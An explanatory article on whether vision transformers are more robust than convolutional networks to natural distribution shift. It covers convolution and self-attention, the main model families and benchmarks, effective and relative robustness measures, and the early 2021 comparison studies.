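# Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks to natural distribution shift?

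## What are the two kinds of network, and what is a natural shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "garbage truck". Since 2012, when a network called AlexNet drew attention for its results on the ImageNet benchmark, most image classifiers have been convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the image. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut the image into patches and combine information across them using self-attention, an operation that came from language processing.

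Vision transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs) both do well when the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. Their accuracy falls when the test images differ from the training photographs, for instance when they show objects at odd angles or are drawings. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and a model is robust if it loses little accuracy under one. Several studies in 2021 reported that vision transformers lose less accuracy than CNNs. Judging that claim requires knowing how the two kinds of network work, how people train them, and what the test sets contain.

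### Convolution

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. A convolution places a small grid of weights, called a filter, over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

Suppose every row of the image has the pixel values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, so that a dark area meets a bright one. A 3×3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over the first three columns, each row gives −10 + 10 = 0, so the output is 0. One step to the right, each row gives −10 + 90 = 80, and the three rows add up to 240. The full output is 0, 240, 240, 0. The filter responds to the vertical edge and outputs 0 over flat areas. In a real network, training sets the weights, and each layer has many filters whose outputs feed the next layer.

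The design builds in two assumptions about images. Each output depends only on neighbouring pixels, and the same nine weights apply at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it appears.

The receptive field of an output value is the area of the image that can influence it. After one 3×3 layer, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide. Each output of a second such layer combines 3×3 outputs of the first, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide, and each further layer adds 2 pixels. At that rate, a network would need 112 layers to span an image 224 pixels wide. Designers therefore shrink the grid between stages so that later filters cover more of the image. Even so, a CNN of this kind starts from local patterns and combines distant parts of the image only in its deeper layers.

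### Self-attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original vision transformer, ViT. A typical version cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, flattens each patch into 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), and processes the patches as a language model processes the words in a sentence. Because the next operation does not take the order of the patches into account, the model first adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its position.

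In a self-attention layer the model multiplies each patch's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, and the closeness of the match determines how much of each patch's value enters the result. In matrix form, with all queries stacked in Q, keys in K and values in V:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

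Here d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In an example with three patches, A, B and C, and d = 4, patch A has the query (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 0, 1, 1) for A, (1, 1, 0, 0) for B and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the products gives scores of 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax converts these to weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 40, their weighted sum, roughly 15.1, is the new content of patch A.

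If the content of C changes so that its key equals A's, the weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the result rises to 24.2. A convolution filter keeps the same weights for every image once training ends, whereas attention computes new weights from each image. The formula also doesn't depend on the distance between patches, so a vision transformer can combine any two parts of the picture in its first layer.

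It does use this ability. A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head reaches and found that some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others stayed local, much like early convolutions.

ViT has to learn from data the spatial relations that are built into a CNN. Trained on the standard ImageNet set without strong regularization, ViT scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, it caught up and overtook them. So the comparison between the architectures has depended on the amount of training data since the first ViT paper.

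### The models that recur

**ResNet** is the standard CNN. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made very deep networks trainable by adding shortcut connections, which add a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x). If F(x) is zero, the block passes its input through unchanged. The versions have from 18 to 152 layers, and ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, is the usual baseline.

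**BiT** is a family of enlarged ResNets that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). They widened the layers to up to four times their usual width. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch of images, with methods that do not depend on the batch. The name R101x3, for example, means a 101-layer ResNet at three times the usual width.

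**ViT** comes in Base, Large and Huge sizes, with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. ViT-L/16 is the Large model with 16-pixel patches.

**DeiT** has the same architecture as ViT but a different training procedure. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained it on the standard ImageNet set alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a ViT of the same size and image resolution. The small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters, which makes it the natural model to compare with ResNet-50.

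**Swin** is a vision transformer that brings back some features of the CNN. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) started from finer patches of 4×4 pixels, which means 3,136 patches for a 224×224 image, and confined self-attention to windows of 7×7 patches. Each patch then draws on the 49 patches in its own window instead of all 3,136. The windows shift from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. The network also merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, which gives it the same shrinking grids as a ResNet.

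**ConvNeXt** is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble the Swin transformer. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step, without adding attention. They gave it a patchify stem (a first layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches), larger 7×7 filters, and fewer activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. These changes raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.4%, already above the Swin model that uses a similar amount of computation. They reported that the finished ConvNeXt also competes with transformers on robustness.

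Swin is a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with some features of transformers. A comparison between them therefore has far fewer differences to account for than one between ViT and ResNet.

### Data and training recipes

Researchers compare nearly all of these models on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Papers usually treat the validation images as the test set and report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right. This is the model's clean accuracy. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes.

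Many of the models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to classify a large collection of images such as ImageNet-21K. In fine-tuning, researchers replace its final layer with one that has an output for each class of the target task, then train the network further on the target images. The extra data can improve accuracy considerably. The largest BiT network scores 81.3% on ImageNet-1K when trained on that set alone, and 85.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

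The rest of the procedure is the training recipe. Its main part is the optimizer, which adjusts the weights after each batch of images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, using the same step size for all of them. AdamW keeps a running record of each weight's gradients and uses it to scale that weight's step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a longer schedule has more epochs.

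Augmentation alters the training images so that the network never trains on exactly the same image twice. Older training recipes crop and mirror the images. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits such as rotations and colour changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers. Regularization covers further measures against memorizing the training set. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, and stochastic depth skips random layers during training.

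The recipes for BiT and DeiT on ImageNet-1K show how far apart the customs of the two families once were:

| | BiT | DeiT-B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Epochs | 90 | 300 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Augmentation | random crops, mirroring | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing |
| Regularization | weight decay 0.0001 | weight decay 0.05, label smoothing, stochastic depth |

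These training choices substantially affect the accuracy of both kinds of network. When Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-B with SGD rather than AdamW, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. Removing Mixup and CutMix instead lowered it to 75.8%. Liu and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the architecture.

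### Natural and synthetic shift

A shift is natural if it comes from how people made or collected unmodified images, and synthetic if someone produced it by editing existing images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because the maker of a synthetic test can state exactly what changed in each pixel, whereas natural shifts may alter lighting, composition and the type of object together in ways that nobody has a formula for.

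**ImageNetV2** is the mildest of the natural test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind the ImageNet validation set as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, check the labels, and drew 10,000 images. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point, too small to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues attribute it to slightly harder images, since keeping only the easiest candidates almost restored the old scores. The size of the real drop is open to dispute. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that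 correcting for statistical biases in the set's construction leaves a drop of 3.6%.

**ObjectNet**'s photographs differ much more from ImageNet's. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the dataset's makers crowd-sourced the pictures while controlling background, rotation and viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its back in an unlikely room. Evaluations of ImageNet models use the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K.

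**ImageNet-A** consists of photographs that a CNN got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other sources, and tested two ResNet-50 classifiers on them. They discarded an image if either network classified any of ten crops correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 images to 8,925. A further filter for variety of errors left 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and they estimated human accuracy on it at about 90%. The images are unedited, but selecting them by ResNet errors biases comparisons between ResNets and other models.

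**ImageNet-R** and **ImageNet-Sketch** contain renditions and sketches instead of ordinary photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, collected mainly by searching Flickr for words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students removed the errors. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.

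These two sets are natural in the sense that nobody altered test photographs to make them; the cartoon lighthouse, for example, was drawn as a cartoon. They still differ greatly from anything a camera would normally record, and by design from the training data, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Colour and surface texture, which a classifier can use in photographs, are often missing or misleading. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. A model that does well on these sets can handle abstraction and odd textures, but not necessarily a new camera or a new country.

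**ImageNet-C** is the main synthetic test. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images. They applied each kind at five levels of severity, producing 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

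The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE). Because fog, say, does more harm than a change in brightness, the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet on the same corruption. If E is the error rate at severity s under corruption c, then

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and mCE is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. **Lower is better.** AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested scores 76.7.

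A model can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate in general. On undamaged images, ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), and corruption narrows that lead. Later work therefore prefers effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) introduced **Stylized-ImageNet** in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made it with style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another while keeping its outlines. They used the same technique to produce a cat with the skin of an elephant, which a ResNet-50 classified as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. They then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet to push it toward recognizing shapes. Taori's team used a stylized version of the ImageNet test set as one of their synthetic shifts.

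Researchers disagree about how well robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that it was a weak predictor at best. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, however, two augmentation methods that help on ImageNet-C together cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The same study found that no augmentation method helped much when the test photographs of shop fronts came from France instead of North America. Synthetic tests seem to predict natural robustness reasonably well only when the natural shift also changes texture, so a transformer's lead on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of a lead on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

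## How can robustness be told apart from higher accuracy?

Accuracy under distribution shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a network that recognizes objects better in general will usually do better on shifted photographs too. An architecture that raises clean accuracy therefore tends to look more robust, whether or not it is. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on photographs from another source, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second gets more of the shifted photographs right, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

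### Effective robustness

The remedy that Taori and colleagues propose starts from ordinary models. They plot the clean accuracy of many such models against their accuracy on the shifted test set and fit a trend, β. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below that trend:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. A model with ρ = 0 does exactly as well under shift as its clean accuracy predicts.

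The trend comes closest to a straight line when both axes show logits instead of percentages. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On this scale the step from 90% to 91% is almost three times as long as the step from 50% to 51%, so progress counts for more when few errors remain. Linear regression on the logits gives a slope w and an intercept b, and the baseline is then

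$$\beta(x)=\text{expit}(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b)$$

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy.

For an invented shift with w = 1 and b = −0.5, the line is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61. A CNN with 76% clean accuracy has odds of 3.17 to 1, which fall to 1.92 to 1, or 65.8% accuracy. A transformer with 81% clean accuracy has odds of 4.26 to 1, which fall to 2.59 to 1, or 72.1%. If the CNN scores exactly what the line predicts and the transformer scores 72.5%, the transformer leads by 6.7 points under the shift. Its higher clean accuracy accounts for 6.3 of those points, and its effective robustness is the remaining 0.4, or 40 images in a test set of 10,000.

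Comparing the drops instead of the scores doesn't solve the problem. On this line, a model with 76% clean accuracy loses 10.2 points and a model with 81% loses 8.9, although neither is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. The share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under the shift has the same flaw, since it rises from 87% to 89%. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a paper on vision transformers, calls this share "effective robustness". It notes the conflict with the older definition, but its figures still can't be compared with values of ρ.

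### Relative robustness

A high ρ does not make a model useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can produce a high ρ. A model on the invented line might have 81% clean accuracy and 72.1% accuracy under shift. If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes half of the time, those scores fall to about 40.6% and 36.1%. The line predicts 29.3% under shift for a model with 40.6% clean accuracy, so the modified model has an effective robustness of +6.8 points.

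Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying some intervention to f, then

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

For the guessing model, τ is −36 points. A useful intervention should make both ρ and τ positive.

The two measures can also have opposite signs in real networks. Adversarial training trains a network on images whose pixels an algorithm has changed slightly to cause errors. Taori and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained this way and tested them on short video clips, counting a prediction as wrong if the network failed on any of several similar frames. On one of the two video sets, ρ averaged +4.3 points and τ averaged −8.5. On average, the networks did better on this test than expected from their clean accuracy, but worse than an ordinary ResNet-50.

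If replacing the CNN with the transformer counts as the intervention in the invented case, τ is the raw lead of 6.7 points. That lead matters to someone choosing a model, but the 0.4 is the figure relevant to whether transformers are more robust than CNNs of equal clean accuracy.

### What the testbed of 204 models found

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. These include 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet-1K without any specific measure against distribution shift. Another 86 use such a measure, for instance data augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 were trained on substantially more data. Only the 78 standard models determine the baseline.

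The lines fit well. The share of the variation that the line accounts for (r²) rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2. It is 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. Architecture made little difference beyond its effect on clean accuracy. AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, lies 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 line. ResNet-101, with 77.4%, lies on the line. DenseNet-161, a CNN whose layers are connected differently, lies 0.1 points above it, with 77.1%.

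Individual models scatter a little around the line. GoogLeNet, an early and compact CNN, is 1.0 points above it, and the usual ResNet-50 is 0.8 points below. A second ResNet-50 in the same testbed has nearly the same clean accuracy (76.14% against 76.13%) but an effective robustness of −0.4. Two copies of one architecture can therefore differ by 0.4 points, so a lead of that size over a single CNN is very weak evidence that a transformer is more robust.

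The 78 baseline models all predate vision transformers. They differ in depth, width and connections, so the testbed is good evidence that redesigning a CNN does not move it off the line. But it cannot show whether replacing convolution with self-attention would move a model off the line.

The testbed also shows a weak link between synthetic and natural robustness. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions correlates with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at only r = 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation is −0.05. Effective robustness to corruptions correlates more strongly with effective robustness on the video frames, at r = 0.61 and 0.52.

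Such gains can be limited to certain shifts. One of the ResNet-50s was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the two augmentation methods that together reduced errors on ImageNet-R. It averages 58.3% on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the usual ResNet-50. Its effective robustness is about 10 points on ImageNet-R but −0.1 on ImageNetV2.

Larger and more varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't help every model. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images at Google had −0.2.

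### How far the trend holds

Miller and colleagues tested many more kinds of model. They fitted a line to the accuracies of 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using the probit, a close relative of the logit, and found an R² of 0.996. Their largest experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and 1,060 models followed a line with an R² of 0.997 on a newly collected test set. These models included random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare raw pixels and have no convolutional layers.

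Changing the model size, optimizer settings or regularization moved models along the line but not off it, as did stopping training early or training on 1% to 80% of the images. On shifts of this kind, a better recipe should therefore raise accuracy on both test sets together and leave ρ near zero.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why so many methods might share a line. Picture two classes of images as clouds of points around the centres μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has the accuracy

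$$\text{acc}_1=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand, so the push hardly affects the classifier. What remains is

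$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

This is a straight line on probit axes, with the same slope for every linear classifier that had no information about the direction of the push. Pretraining on other data could supply such information and lift a model above the line. An architecture might also rise above the line if its built-in assumptions suited a particular shift. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and random pushes, so it can't rule this out for real networks and photographs.

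Miller and colleagues wrote that architecture may not affect the gap between clean and shifted accuracy, and they counted vision transformers among the models that follow the trend. But the only vision transformer in their model lists is a version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Its position relative to the trend line therefore reflects its data as well as its architecture.

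Later collections of models come closer to testing whether the architectures differ in effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) includes three sizes of ViT among its ImageNet models, most of which are ResNets. Across all these models, the standard deviation of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only about half a point, which leaves little room for a difference between the architectures. On ObjectNet it is over 4 points. The paper averages the ViTs together with the other models, so its results do not show whether transformers account for any of that wider spread.

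*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of CNNs and transformers. Across 78 baseline models trained from scratch on ImageNet, accuracy under distribution shift again rose linearly with ImageNet accuracy, and the trend was strong. Of 55 pretrained models with widely varying architectures, none scored more than 1.8 points above the baseline trend on ImageNetV2, but some scored far above it on ImageNet-Sketch. If transformers have a substantial advantage at equal accuracy, it is therefore more likely to appear on sketches or ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2.

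### What can distort the measure

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line. Suppose that transformers scored 2 points higher under shift than CNNs with the same clean accuracy. A line fitted to the CNNs alone would give the transformers a ρ of 2. A line fitted to equal numbers of both would give the transformers +1 and the CNNs −1. If the transformers were also the most accurate models in the collection, the line could be steeper and hide most of the difference. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline may depend on architecture as well as on clean accuracy.

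Unequal training data is a more serious problem. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked better when the standard test set did not match its training data, because the mismatch lowered its accuracy on that set and therefore the accuracy that the line predicted on ImageNetV2.

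Their solution is to predict accuracy under shift from both standard test sets at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\beta(x,y)=\text{expit}(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b)$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard sets. The plane improved on a single line most in a comparison with models trained on LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. On ImageNet-R, the line explained 22% of the variation and the plane explained 98%. Across four shifts, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to zero. The method requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so it can't be used on models with private training data. When comparing architectures, it is simpler to train both networks on the same data. Otherwise, a transformer's effective robustness may come from the large collection it was pretrained on,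 as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) argues for CLIP.

The result can even depend on when researchers stop training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BiT networks on ImageNet after pretraining on a large Google dataset, and measured them after every epoch. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose at first but vanished by the end of fine-tuning, even though accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept improving. Some effective robustness remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Randomly initialized networks had no significant effective robustness at any point. A briefly fine-tuned transformer could therefore show more effective robustness than a fully fine-tuned CNN for reasons unrelated to attention.

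Finally, some shifts have no usable line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Networks with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new samples. When results are this scattered, a model can lie far above the fitted line without that meaning much, so values of ρ should be reported with the quality of the fit. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) even documents cases where models with higher clean accuracy do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with features irrelevant to the label can be enough to cause such a reversal.

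### Comparing models of equal accuracy

A matched-accuracy comparison avoids fitting a line. It takes two models, f and g, with the same clean accuracy. The baseline then predicts the same score for both, and it cancels when one effective robustness is subtracted from the other:

$$\rho(f)-\rho(g)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\text{acc}_2(g)$$

If two models have the same accuracy on the original test set, the difference in their accuracy under shift equals the difference in their effective robustness. This holds regardless of the shape of the trend that predicts accuracy under shift from original accuracy, or which models are used to fit it.

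The models being compared must have closely matched clean accuracy. On the invented line, a one-point difference in clean accuracy near 80% corresponds to about 1.3 points under shift, so a transformer with clean accuracy one point higher than a CNN's should score about 1.3 points higher under shift even if it is no more robust. Where the trend is steeper, as on ImageNet-A for models more accurate than ResNet-50, even half a point of clean accuracy can correspond to several points under shift.

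Bhojanapalli (2021) lists raw accuracies that allow this kind of comparison. ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50x3, a ResNet-50 three times as wide, were both trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images.

| Test set | ViT-L/32 | ResNet-50x3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (clean) | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 70.9% | 64.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 22.8% | 31.2% |

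The transformer does much better than the ResNet on synthetic corruptions, equally well on renditions, and worse on ImageNet-A. The ResNet's clean accuracy is half a point higher, which may explain part of its lead on ImageNet-A. Someone who reported only one of these tests could argue from this pair that transformers are more robust, equally robust or less robust, depending on the test.

The ranking of architectures can also change with the strength of the shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that increases shifts such as snow or a painting style in small steps, found such a change as the painting style grew stronger. A comparison of one pair of models at a single level of difficulty is therefore weak evidence. It is much better to compare several pairs on several shifts.

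Researchers can also match whole groups of models by accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) leaves out CNNs from before 2020, the year ViT appeared, and the remaining CNNs and transformers have equal accuracy as groups. This removes the advantage a newer family would have over much older networks. However, matching groups or single pairs does not guarantee that the models were trained on the same data or with the same recipe. A small transformer trained on a long schedule with heavy augmentation can reach the same clean accuracy as a larger CNN trained on a short schedule with plain crops. Any difference under shift could then come from the size, the schedule or the augmentation.

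## What did the first studies claim?

The claim that vision transformers are more robust than CNNs goes back largely to four studies that appeared between March and June 2021. They compared ViT, DeiT and related transformers with ResNet-50 or BiT. For most of the tests, the researchers used networks that other groups had trained, so each architecture had its own usual training recipe.

### The effect of pretraining data

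*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) was the earliest of the four studies and reached the most cautious conclusion. It compared all three sizes of ViT with BiT-style ResNets of 23 to 965 million parameters. Most of these networks came in three versions, one trained on ImageNet-1K alone and the other two pre-trained on ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so the comparison shows how the ranking changes with the amount of training data.

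ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 are roughly comparable in size, with 307 and 401 million parameters:

| Pretraining data | Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
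| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |

The transformer does worse than the ResNet on all four tests with ImageNet-1K alone, but better on all four with either of the larger collections. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs with enough pretraining data are at least as robust as ResNets. They also noted that a network's relative accuracy on clean images generally predicts its relative accuracy on the other sets. That fits the table, where the transformer is more accurate under shift only when it is also more accurate on clean images.

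Training data affects accuracy here far more than architecture does. Replacing ImageNet-1K with JFT-300M raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 47 points for ViT-L/16 and 38 points for the ResNet, whereas the two networks differ by at most 7 points on that test when trained on the same data. ViT-L/16 also needs more data than ImageNet-1K provides to outperform the smaller ViT-B/16. It scores 4 points lower than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R with ImageNet-1K, but 12 points higher with JFT-300M. ViTs gain more than ResNets from added parameters on every test with JFT-300M, but only on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-21K.

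Bhojanapalli and colleagues warned against reading much into ImageNet-A, given its selection by ResNet-50 errors.

### ViT against BiT on six test sets

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made a much stronger claim, that ViTs are inherently more robust. They held the pretraining data constant, with every ViT and BiT in the comparison pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The main pair was ViT-L/16, with 85.2% clean accuracy, and the BiT network m-r101x3, with 84.7% and about a quarter more parameters. The training recipes still differed, since ViT used the Adam optimizer and dropout (switching off random units during training) and BiT used SGD without dropout.

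The most quoted result comes from ImageNet-A. Paul and Chen reported that ViT-L/16 achieved 28.10% accuracy, "4.3x higher" than the convolutional network BiT m-r101x3. However, their appendix implies that the 4.3x figure comes from a comparison with a smaller BiT model, which has 45 million parameters.

On ImageNet-C, where a lower mCE is better, ViT-L/16 scored 45.45 and m-r101x3 scored 58.27. ViT-L/16 also beat a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix to resist image corruptions (53.6). Paul and Chen found that ViT led consistently on every corruption except reduced contrast. On ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's answer changes as an image is altered in small steps, the mean flip rate was 33 for ViT-L/16 and 50 for BiT. ViTs also did better than BiTs on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-O, which tests whether a model gives low confidence to objects from classes it wasn't trained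 on.

The result on the sixth set, ImageNet-9, was less favourable than Paul and Chen's summary suggests. The set contains objects cut from ImageNet pictures and pasted onto other backgrounds. In one version the new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in another it comes from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second shows how much a model relies on the background.

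| Network | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 88.49% | 81.68% | 6.81 |
| BiT m-r101x3 | 81.19% | 76.62% | 4.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |

ViT-L/16 is more accurate than BiT on both versions, but its accuracy drops more when the background no longer matches the object. This BiT also scores below ResNet-50 here, which is odd because it is almost 9 points more accurate than the baseline ResNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures. That raises doubts about how Paul and Chen evaluated BiT.

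### Hidden patches and missing textures

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet validation picture into 196 squares and blacked out a random selection. With half of the squares gone, DeiT-S classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, a network of nearly the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly. With 90% of the squares gone, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37%. The results were similar when they hid mainly the object or mainly the background.

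The 70-point gap is too large to dismiss, but DeiT has two advantages on this test. The black squares match DeiT's patches in size and number, so the remaining patches can reach the network undamaged, whereas a CNN's filters run across the artificial edges. DeiT was also trained with random erasing, which blanks out rectangles in the training images. Few real photographs are missing half their content in a checkerboard of black squares.

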